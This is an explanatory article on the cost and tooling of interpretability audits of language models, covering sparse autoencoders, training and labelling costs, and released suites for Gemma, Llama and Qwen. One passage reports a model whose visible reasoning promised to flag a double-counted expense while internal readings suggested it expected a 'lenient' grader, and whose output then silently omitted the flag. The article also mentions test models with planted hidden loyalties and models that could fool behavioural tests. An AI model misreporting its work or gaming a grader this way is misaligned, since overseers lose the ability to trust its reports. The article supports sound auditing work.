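# What interpretability audits cost, and whether released tools let developers of open models run them

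## What an interpretability audit looks at

An interpretability audit examines a language model's internal activity for behaviour that the model's answers may not show. It is part of a wider practice, alignment auditing, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes as investigating AI systems for "hidden or unintended behaviors". An audit may take place before or after a model's release. The usual targets include flattery of users, help with misuse, reasoning that does not match the final answer, goals that no developer intended, and attempts to get round safeguards.

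Most of an audit consists of asking questions and reading answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the AI company's tests of that model, reports that experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. Anthropic also generated tens of thousands of transcripts in targeted test scenarios and automatically screened 15% of the transcripts from the model's reinforcement-learning training. The whole investigation took "many person-days of expert time".

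### Why look inside as well as ask

A model can pass every test an auditor thinks of and still behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic concedes in the same document that a sufficiently clever model could fool its behavioural tests. For most models, it probably matters more that some behaviour appears only in particular circumstances. For example, some of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built for testing auditors have secret geopolitical loyalties, which a tester who never brings up geopolitics may never see.

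One case from the Opus 5 audit illustrates what internal readings can add to a transcript. The model had to audit some expenses, and the prompt did not mention grading. One receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point in the text, a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions returned phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient". The final output contained the double-counted total and no note. An auditor with only the transcript would have seen the wrong total and the missing note, but no explanation for either. The descriptions offer an explanation, though a second network generated them and they may be wrong. Anthropic also took the readings from an earlier snapshot of the model, not the released version.

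Auditors call a tool white-box if it reads or changes a model's internals, and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs. White-box tools need access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download an open model and inspect its weights, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot. In controlled tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, however, an automated auditor did best with black-box tools, so white-box tools are not always better.

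### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each token separately. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which is the only channel between earlier and later layers.

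An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Auditors can read activations at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention part, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP adds its output. The first two are what that layer contributes, while the residual stream carries everything accumulated so far. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers all three sites in Google's open Gemma 2 models. The 2B model has 26 layers and therefore 78 sites, and the 9B model has 42 layers and 126 sites.

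### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each number in an MLP's internal activation vector is the output of one neuron. Some neurons stand for a single concept, but most in a large language model do not, so an auditor can't rely on a list of worrying neurons to watch. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

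The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition. A model has many more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and lets the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed, in very small networks with artificial data, that this is useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input, because concepts with overlapping directions are then seldom present together. The overlap still causes interference, in which the presence of one concept slightly changes the readings for others, and the network needs a non-linear step to filter out these changes. One layer can contain both neurons that respond to a single concept and neurons that respond to several. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that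 a network may give each of its most important or frequent concepts its own neuron and compress the rest.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

If concepts are directions, an auditor needs a list of the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list from examples. It describes an activation using a few entries from this large list, then rebuilds the activation from that description. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers reported in *Towards monosemanticity* that they had used an SAE to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 patterns.

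For an activation x with n numbers and a dictionary with M entries, where M is much larger than n, the two halves of the network are:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc and the offset b_enc turn the activation into M scores, one for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by f(x), plus a fixed offset b_dec, to produce the rebuilt activation x̂. This reference calls each dictionary entry a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word to distinguish what the autoencoder has learned from the concepts that the model is supposed to contain, because the two may not match.

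The choice of σ has changed. Early autoencoders used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. TopK autoencoders keep the K highest scores. The Gemma Scope autoencoders use JumpReLU, which leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero.

Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to make the following loss as small as possible:

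L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is λ times the number of nonzero latents. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents at once to rebuild the activation, and nobody could interpret the result.

### A worked example with four latents

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and an autoencoder has learned four directions, which an auditor has labelled French text, recipes, praise for the user, and computer code. For simplicity, both offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and every threshold is 2.5. The model produces the activation x = (2.0, 2.3).

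| Latent | Direction | Score for x | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0 |
| Recipes | (0, 1) | 2.30 | 0 |
| Praise for the user | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Computer code | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.22 | 0 |

Multiplying the activation by the latent's direction, number by number, and adding the products gives each score. For praise, this is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 2.3 = 3.04. Only praise passes the threshold, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as 3.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.82, 2.43). The squared error is about 0.048.

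The autoencoder returns one label. Someone reading the two neurons directly would have found both moderately active and learned little, because the second neuron is positive for recipes, praise and code alike.

French text at 2.0 plus recipes at 2.3 rebuilds the same activation exactly, but uses two active latents. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.048 + 0.1 = 0.148 for the single praise latent and 0.2 for the pair, so training favours the praise latent. If λ is 0.01, the pair has the lower loss. If the text was a French recipe, the answer "praise for the user" is false. Superposition relies on such coincidences being rare. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor release for Google's Gemma 3 models, lists a related fault among the open problems: autoencoders on toy models have merged independent concepts into one latent because merging them reduces the penalty.

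The threshold can also hide concepts that are only weakly present. French text at a strength of 2 would leave all four scores below 2.5, so the autoencoder would return nothing. An auditor who finds no trace of a concept therefore knows only that no latent for it crossed its threshold.

Real dictionaries are far larger. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer of each Gemma 3 model they cover, with a target of 10 or 100 latents active at a time.

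### Measures of quality

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1 in the example. A low L0 makes an activation easier to read but usually harder to rebuild accurately.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the activation's variation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so lower is better. It equals the autoencoder's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If the average in the example were (0, 0), guessing it would give a squared error of 2.0² + 2.3² = 9.29, and the FVU would be 0.048 / 9.29, or about 0.5%. In practice, FVU is calculated over many tokens.

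Delta loss is the rise in the model's prediction error when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. It depends on how sensitive the model's later layers are to the errors in the rebuilt activation, whereas the FVU treats all errors alike. Lieberum and colleagues found that delta loss was consistently higher in the residual stream than at the other two sites, although the FVU was about the same at all three. They conjecture that because the residual stream carries everything, a small error there does more damage than a large error in one layer's contribution.

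All of these measure how well the autoencoder copies activations, not whether a latent stands for one concept or whether its label is right. Both Gemma Scope papers note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to measure an autoencoder's quality.

### Labels, and what an auditor does with them

A trained autoencoder's latents are numbered but have no descriptions. When there are tens of thousands of them, people rely on automated labelling, in which a language model describes each one. McDougall and colleagues show the model passages on which a latent is active and passages on which it is not, and ask for a description. They then give the model that description and a shuffled list of passages, and ask it to pick out those on which the latent is active. Latents that are rarely active tend to do better on this test. A description that passes may still be wrong for text outside the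 test.

Sheshadri and colleagues give a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 50 general investigative prompts, record its activations at layer 50, and list the 50 strongest latents at every token. A language model then scores whether the latents at each token share a theme, and the tool discards tokens whose latents do not, since those are probably noise. An investigator agent, a language model told to find out what is wrong with the Llama model, reads the remaining latents and decides what to ask it next.

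### Related instruments

A transcoder is a sparse network like an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation rather than a state, as an autoencoder's do. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of several layers together. Researchers use both kinds to build attribution graphs, which show the latents that led to one output.

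A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on activations from several layers or several models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in a preliminary note. A crosscoder trained on several layers can use a single latent for a concept that the model spreads across them. An auditor can also train one on two versions of a model, which gives them a shared dictionary, and look for latents that belong mainly to one version.

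### The cost of the instrument and the cost of using it

An audit with these tools has two costs. The first is the fixed cost of building the instrument for a given model, which involves collecting activations, training autoencoders, and labelling their latents. An autoencoder with M latents on activations of n numbers has about 2Mn weights, and a full suite needs at least one autoencoder per site. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, raised the concern that autoencoders could be orders of magnitude larger than the models they explain, and too expensive for large models. Making Gemma Scope took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

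The recurring cost applies to every version of the model that someone wants to audit. It covers running the model on suitable prompts, reading the latents, following up the suspicious ones, checking whether the instrument still describes this version, and any retraining if it does not. Much of this cost is people's time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names the demand on researchers' time as a major obstacle to auditing, and the company built automated auditors partly for that reason.

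If F is the fixed cost and r the recurring cost, a group that audits N versions of one model pays F/N + r for each version. If another organisation releases the instrument for free, the group pays only r.

Open models have many versions because developers fine-tune them, which means training a base model further on examples of the task at hand. Start-ups, software teams inside larger firms, university groups, public bodies and hobbyists all do this. Fine-tuning can take little training. For one set of their test models, Sheshadri and colleagues changed a 70-billion-parameter model's behaviour with a single pass over 6,000 transcripts. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They planted those behaviours on purpose, but a developer with a carelessly assembled dataset could do something similar by accident.

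Few such developers are likely to employ anyone who can interpret latents. Fine-tuning requires good data and a sensible test of the task, and a team that needs one engineer for a few weeks will not hire an interpretability researcher as well. Specialists are also scarce. Anthropic has its own interpretability team, yet it describes recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful comparisons as "near-impossible". In a small team, the engineer who did the fine-tuning will usually do the audit, if anyone does.

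## What it costs to train sparse autoencoders on every layer

A developer who wants autoencoders for a whole model pays to run the model to produce activations, store the activations, train the autoencoders, repeat the training at several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and label the latents. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, is a convenient example because an academic group has built a full suite for it. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and a transcoder for its MLP. They trained each of these with dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents, which makes 256 networks.

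### The bill for an 8-billion-parameter model

An autoencoder with M latents has about 2Mn weights. With n at 4,096, that is about 268 million weights for 32,768 latents and 1.07 billion for 131,072. The 256 autoencoders, 128 of each size, have about 172 billion weights in total, roughly 21 times as many as the language model.

In the table, P is the number of weights in the language model, T the number of training tokens, S the number of places where the developer reads activations, and b the number of bytes per number.

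| Cost | Formula | Amount for a billion tokens | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model once | 2PT operations | 1.6 × 10¹⁹, or 9 GPU-hours | $27 |
| Storing the activations | bnTS bytes | 1,050 TB | $21,000 a month |
| Training both dictionary sizes | 12nTS × (sum of the Ms) operations | 1.0 × 10²¹, or 570 GPU-hours | $1,700 |
| Each further sparsity level | the training cost again | 570 GPU-hours | $1,700 |
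| Labelling every latent | latents × (tokens read × price + tokens written × price) | 21 million labels | $4,600 to $115,000 |

The dollar figures are calculated from assumed round prices of $3 for an hour on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and $20 a month for each terabyte of cloud storage. The hours assume that the H100 works at half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The labelling estimate assumes that a language model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 50 for each latent, at a price between $0.10 and $2.50 per million tokens read and four times as much per million written. If a price changes, the costs that depend on it change in proportion.

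At these prices, a month of storage costs about twelve times as much as training. Only labelling with an expensive model can cost more.

### Running the model and keeping its activations

A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, which gives the 2 in 2PT. One run produces the activations for every layer, so running the model adds little compute if the developer does it once. A run for a single early layer takes even less because it can stop at that layer.

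Storing the activations is harder. A token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation at one site takes 8,192 bytes in 16-bit numbers, so a billion tokens at one site fill about 8 TB. Training also has to read this data quickly, because an autoencoder is a shallow network that finishes a batch in a fraction of a second. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep up with training a single autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They built shared servers that read the data once for several training jobs.

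*Llama Scope* avoids this storage by streaming activations. The language model fills a buffer in the GPU's memory with activations, and the autoencoder trains on random samples from it. When training has used half of the buffer, the model refills it and the software reshuffles the contents, because activations from the same document resemble one another. One Nvidia A100 GPU can train an autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter model this way. *Llama Scope* estimates that saving the activations first would have required about 2 TB of disk and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. At 8 KB per token, 2 TB holds about 250 million tokens, far fewer than Google's billions, although the paper does not state how many tokens each autoencoder was trained on.

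Streamed activations aren't stored, so if a developer later wants a different dictionary size at the same place, the model has to produce them again. He and colleagues estimate this redundant work at one to two times the original. Producing activations can be a large part of the total computation. Training the smaller dictionary takes about 1.6 billion operations per token, while running the whole 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion. If the model were run separately and in full for each of the 256 networks, those runs would use about four times as many operations as training all the networks. Training several networks on one stream avoids much of this, as long as they fit in memory together.

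### Training and sweeping

Using each of the 2Mn weights takes two operations per token, and calculating how to adjust it takes about four more. Training therefore takes about 6 × 2Mn = 12Mn operations per token.

A timing from Gemma Scope supports the formula. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's AI processors, and calculated that the chips ran at 50.8% of their peak. Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584 numbers, so the formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per batch. Each chip's peak is 123 trillion operations per second, so finishing a batch in 45 milliseconds means running the eight chips at 52% of their peak. At this speed, they would process 8 billion tokens in about a day.

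Developers usually train more than one autoencoder at each site because they can't know in advance which sparsity will suit the task. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained several at each site with different sparsity penalties. Training at K sparsity levels multiplies the training cost in the table by K. For the Llama suite at 8 billion tokens and five sparsity levels, the total is about 23,000 GPU-hours, or $69,000.

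Larger dictionaries cost proportionally more and usually rebuild activations better. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported regular scaling laws that link error to the number of latents and the compute budget. It also described a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations, and found that larger dictionaries generally did better on its quality measures. In an example from He and colleagues, the larger dictionary for layer 15 has a latent that is active only on Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller ones is a general latent for historical movements. An auditor looking for a narrow behaviour may need the larger dictionary, since the smaller one might capture that behaviour only in a broad latent that looks harmless.

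To limit the training needed for Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of only two sizes and two sparsity levels on every layer. They trained a denser grid, with up to four sizes and three sparsity levels, on just four layers of each model. Anyone who wants an intermediate setting at another layer has to train that autoencoder themselves.

### What Google spent on Gemma Scope

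Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders in its main release and over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and needed about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of disk space for the activations.

In the announcement on DeepMind's website, Lieberum and colleagues also put the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, which is consistent with the GPT-3 comparison. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B has about 9.2 billion weights and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.6 × 10²².

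The training formula gives nearly the same result, 5.9 × 10²² operations, when applied to the sizes, sites and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues list, with five sparsity levels for each. It also shows roughly where the compute went.

| Part of the suite | Tokens per autoencoder | Estimated share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 latents, all 126 sites of the 9B model | 8 billion | 48% |
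| About a million latents, three layers each of the 2B and 9B models | 16 billion | 30% |
| 65,536 latents, all 78 sites of the 2B model | 8 billion | 10% |
| 16,384 latents, all sites of both models, with one set of transcoders | 4 billion | 5% |
| Everything else | 4 or 8 billion | 7% |

Training the narrowest dictionaries at every site of both models accounts for about a twentieth of the total cost, while training million-latent dictionaries on six layers accounts for almost a third. The numbers of latents and tokens therefore affect the cost of such a suite at least as much as the number of layers does.

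At half of an H100's peak speed, 6.3 × 10²² operations take about 35,000 GPU-hours, or $105,000 at $3 an hour. Half may be optimistic for a smaller team. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives timings for ordinary full-precision training on one H100 that work out at about a sixth of the peak. At that speed the same suite would take about 105,000 GPU-hours and cost $315,000. Neither sum includes failed runs, tuning or salaries. A well-funded research group could pay this, but a start-up that has fine-tuned one model for one product probably would not.

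### Storage rent against compute

At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 20 PiB costs about $450,000 a month, more than either estimate of the training compute cost. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion autoencoder weights. At the same rate, that storage would cost about $2.2 million a month.

Lieberum and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about their own costs. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This does not hold at rental prices. The 8 billion activations for one site of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB, which costs about $2,200 a month to store. Running the whole model over those 8 billion tokens again costs about $250 (82 GPU-hours) at half the peak speed, or about $740 at a sixth of it, and also produces the activations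 for the other 125 sites. The results probably differ because Google owns its disks and chips and compared internal costs, which can be very different from what a cloud customer pays. Lieberum and colleagues say that the result depends on the infrastructure, and that generating activations during training is better when disk space is short or the developer already knows the exact settings.

For an outside group that rents everything, streaming is probably better. A group that stores activations can halve its storage bill by using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, and He and colleagues used 16-bit ones without finding a loss of accuracy.

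### The cost of labels

The cost of labelling depends on the number of latents and on how much text the labelling model reads for each. In a test on 768 latents, He and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 passages on which each latent was most active and asked it to describe the pattern and rate its consistency. Their prompt lists an activation value beside every token, which makes it several times longer than the text itself. At 25 tokens per passage and about four prompt tokens per token of text, 20 passages come to 2,000 prompt tokens, the figure assumed in the table.

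The Llama suite has about 21 million latents. Labelling all of them means reading about 42 billion tokens, which costs about $4,600 with a cheap labelling model and $115,000 with an expensive one. Checking the descriptions, as McDougall and colleagues do, takes at least one more query per latent and could double the cost. Some of this money is wasted on latents that can't be interpreted. When He and colleagues read through part of their sample by hand, they could not interpret about 10% of the latents.

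A latent's label can vary a lot with the method used to write it. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of released suites, one latent in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has two labels, both written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One is "language relating to financial costs and cost-effectiveness, including numerical dollar amounts", and the other is "cost". An auditor who saw only the short label could not tell whether the latent was about money or about costs in a wider sense.

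The obvious way to save money is to label only the latents that turn up during an audit. If an audit turns up 5,000 different latents, the labelling model reads 10 million tokens, which costs between $1 and $25, plus a little for the tokens it writes. But the auditor can then no longer search the full dictionary by description. Checking whether a model has any latent for deceiving users, and then looking for text that activates it, requires labels for latents that have not yet appeared.

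### Networks that span several layers

Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders cost much more to train than autoencoders for single layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, with separate decoder weights for each. A model with L layers therefore needs L encoder matrices but L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. Doubling the number of layers from 32 to 64 raises the number of decoders from 528 to 2,080. The network in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, for an 18-layer model, would have 171.

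For the 8-billion-parameter model with 32,768 latents per layer, each matrix has about 134 million weights. Thirty-two separate transcoders would have 8.6 billion weights in total, and one cross-layer transcoder would have about 75 billion. In a straightforward implementation, the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of weights.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation with sparse kernels, routines that skip the parts of a matrix multiplication that would only add zeros. In a network with 262,144 latents, of which 150 are active on a token, the decoder needs about one column in every 1,750. Skipping the rest makes the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. But the weights still have to fit in memory, and their number still grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues split the decoder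 across many devices to hold them, so sparse kernels do not make it possible to train a large cross-layer transcoder on one GPU.

They also saved training time by starting from autoencoders and transcoders they had already trained on single layers. Joining these without filtering produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often have latents for nearly the same concept. So they went through the layers in order, and for each latent they picked, they excluded the most similar one in every later layer. They began training the combined network with a high target for the number of active latents and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

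After training, the decoder directions were still fairly close to where they started. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations. It could also mean that the network inherited their faults, and starting from these latents may make it harder to learn a concept that every single-layer autoencoder missed. Even with these savings, the team trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and their crosscoders cover four layers of each model.

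### Cheaper training

A developer can save money by leaving out most of the sites. Suppose a suite for Gemma 2 9B covered only the residual stream, with 16,384 latents, one sparsity level and 4 billion tokens. It would take about 66 GPU-hours to train, plus 41 to run the model. That would cost about $320 at half of the H100's peak speed and perhaps $1,000 at a sixth. The suite would not show what each layer's attention and MLP contributed, and its dictionaries would be coarse. Some audits need even less, such as the one by Sheshadri and colleagues, whose automated auditor had an autoencoder tool that reads a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. However, a concept may be easier to see at a layer that was left out.

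*Group-SAE* (2024) trains one autoencoder for each group of layers instead of one for each layer. With groups of four, a 32-layer model would need eight autoencoders per site. Each has a limited number of features to cover every layer in its group, so it may leave out a concept that matters at only one of them.

Ordinary training optimises an autoencoder to copy activations accurately, whether or not its errors affect the model's predictions. End-to-end training instead puts the rebuilt activation into the model and penalises any change in the model's output probabilities, which takes far more compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) calculates the difference for six autoencoders at a model's middle layer. Each batch needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take four times as much compute as one forward pass. The forward pass also can't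 stop at the middle layer, which doubles the compute, and the six autoencoders can't share activations, which multiplies it by six. Running the model can therefore take up to 48 times as much compute as in ordinary training.

Karvonen trained autoencoders the ordinary way and switched to the combined objective for only the last 25 million tokens, 0.5% to 10% of typical training budgets. This reduced the rise in prediction error (delta loss) by 20 to 50%. In most comparisons it matched or beat full end-to-end training and took about half the time. It did worse with only 20 active latents per token, where the fine-tuning had not converged.

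A lower delta loss does not guarantee more useful latents. On SAEBench, which tests what people can do with an autoencoder's latents, the short fine-tune had mixed effects. Autoencoders with the older ReLU design got better at isolating concepts in a few latents but worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier. TopK autoencoders changed less and in no consistent direction. Someone tracing circuits has good reason to use the method, because large reconstruction errors can hide part of a circuit. The benefit is less clear for an auditor who mostly reads labels.

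**Lower precision.** Memory limits how large a dictionary can be on one GPU. Ordinary training takes 16 bytes per weight: four for the weight, four for its gradient, and eight for two running averages used by the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents for Gemma 2 2B has 4.83 billion weights, so training it takes about 77 GB. That leaves too little room on an 80 GB H100 for the language model and the batch.

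chanind-goodfire compared eleven ways of storing these numbers with fewer bits. Using 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages cut memory for a dictionary of 262,144 latents from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB, and each step took 0.127 seconds instead of 0.179. Recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halved the memory again, at the cost of more time. With both changes, a dictionary of just over a million latents trained on one H100 alongside the language model, using 56.5 GiB and 0.78 seconds per step. At that speed, 500 million tokens take a little over a day and 8 billion take about 18 days.

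The test at a million latents ran for only 200 steps, so it shows that the dictionary fits but not that it is good. The quality measurements stop at 524,288 latents. They also revealed a fault that standard tests had missed. On 113 classification tasks, autoencoders with 8-bit running averages scored the same as full-precision ones, within the noise, but their reconstruction error was 23 times higher on the token that starts each sequence, where Gemma's activations are unusually large. Changing how the optimiser rounds numbers reduced this to about twice the full-precision error and added almost no time. The fault came from the size of the activations rather than their novelty, since a group of unfamiliar tokens with small activations caused no trouble.

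JumpReLU autoencoders, the kind in Gemma Scope, ended up with 70 active latents per token when trained with 8-bit running averages, compared with 17 at full precision and everything else equal. The low-precision updates to the thresholds were so small that rounding erased them. Keeping the running averages for the thresholds at full precision largely fixed this, though the evidence for the explanation is a single short run. A developer who trains JumpReLU autoencoders this way should measure the number of active latents, because the training loss does not reveal the change.

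Most people who train their own autoencoders save money by using far less text than Google did. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen AI, 2026) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for one layer's MLP output, trained on about 50 million tokens. Training took about four hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and at the reported speed more than half of that time was spent collecting activations. The language-model autoencoders in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took about 24 hours each on one A100. At 24 hours each, training 256 autoencoders on a single card would take more than eight months.

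The most ambitious of these efforts, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has one autoencoder for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Each autoencoder has 40,960 latents, allows 50 to be active at a time, and was trained on 110 million tokens of code. The suite has about 27 billion weights. By the same arithmetic as before, training it and running the model would take 13 to 40 H100-hours, or $40 to $120, if everything worked the first time. The autoencoders leave 6% to 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer.

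Training on less text may have little effect on how well an autoencoder captures common concepts. chanind-goodfire trained dictionaries of 32,768 to 524,288 latents on between 114 and 909 million tokens, and the differences in their classification scores were too small for the benchmark to detect. But a concept that appears once in a million tokens turns up only about 50 times in Kroonen AI's training text, compared with about 8,000 times in 8 billion tokens, and an autoencoder may never give a concept its own latent after 50 examples. Hidden behaviour that a developer didn't notice in testing is likely to be rare in ordinary text too.

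The choice of training text matters too. The Qwen3.8 suite was built to speed up code generation by selecting latents for a small model that drafts text ahead of the large one. Its developer kept an earlier version, trained on 50 million tokens, because it reconstructs activations from the model's "thinking" text better. On the suite's own measure, the earlier version loses 8.5% on such text and the final one loses 16%. The autoencoders got worse on this non-code text as they were trained on more coding data. An auditor could reasonably use the suite to look for a tendency to write insecure programs, but it would be poorly suited to finding political bias or flattery.

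## Which tools have been released, and for which models

Google DeepMind has published suites of autoencoders for two generations of its Gemma models, and Alibaba published one for its Qwen models in spring 2026. Academic researchers have published a suite for Meta's Llama models, and Goodfire has released two individual autoencoders for them. Anyone can download the weights of all these autoencoders and run them alongside the matching language model.

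| Release | Models | Where it reads | Latents per autoencoder | Chat versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream | 16,000 to 1 million | Three layers of 9B |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | The same three sites, plus transcoders | 16,000 and 262,000 at every layer; up to 1 million at four layers | All five |
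| Llama Scope (Fudan University and Shanghai laboratories, 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | The same three sites, plus transcoders | 32,768 and 131,072 | None |
| Goodfire (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Residual stream of one layer in each | 65,536 | Both |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba, 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Residual stream of every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | 27B only |

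The last column matters because open models usually come in two versions. The pretrained version has only learned to continue text, while the chat version was trained further to answer as an assistant. A developer building a support bot will normally fine-tune the chat version, but most of these autoencoders outside Gemma Scope 2 were trained on pretrained models.

### The Gemma suites

Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete release. McDougall and colleagues trained four autoencoders at each of the three sites in every layer, and eight transcoders per layer for tracing circuits. The five pretrained and five chat models have 376 layers in total, so there are about 4,500 autoencoders and 3,000 transcoders, not counting the denser grid at four layers of each model.

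An audit needs only a few of these. For finding latents tied to a behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream autoencoders with 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active at a time, from the four densely covered layers. In the 27B model, those are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. One of these autoencoders for the 27B model has 2.8 billion weights and, at four bytes per weight, needs about 11 GB of memory on top of what the language model uses. One for the 4B model needs about 5 GB.

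In a wide dictionary, a latent for a broad concept may stay inactive on text it should catch because a narrower latent activates instead, a problem called feature absorption. For example, if a dictionary has one latent for praise and another for praise of a user's poems, only the second may activate when the praise concerns poems. To reduce absorption, Google DeepMind used a form of Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must rebuild the activation on its own as well as together with the rest. McDougall and colleagues also penalised latents that are active very often, and with a strong version of the penalty no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. That saves an auditor some reading, since a latent that is active in every transcript is little help in understanding any one of them.

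McDougall and colleagues made the autoencoders for the chat models by taking the finished ones for the pretrained models and training them further on conversations. The user prompts came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the matching Gemma model wrote the replies. Because the two sets of autoencoders share a starting point, an auditor can compare a pretrained model with its chat version latent by latent.

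Gemma Scope 2 has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. Developers usually load autoencoders with SAELens, an open-source Python library. They pass it the name of a release, such as "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post", and the name of one autoencoder, such as "layer_17_width_16k_l0_small", and it returns an object that turns activations into latents.

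On the model card for the 4B chat model, McDougall and colleagues give example code for loading layer 12 from a folder that contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is one of the four layers for the 270M model, so the example probably comes from that model's card. An interpretability researcher would spot the mismatch quickly, but an engineer loading an autoencoder for the first time might think the installation was broken.

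### The Llama releases

The fullest interpretability suite for a Llama model is Llama Scope, which researchers at Fudan University and laboratories in Shanghai, not Meta, trained on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor can use it to follow a concept through every layer.

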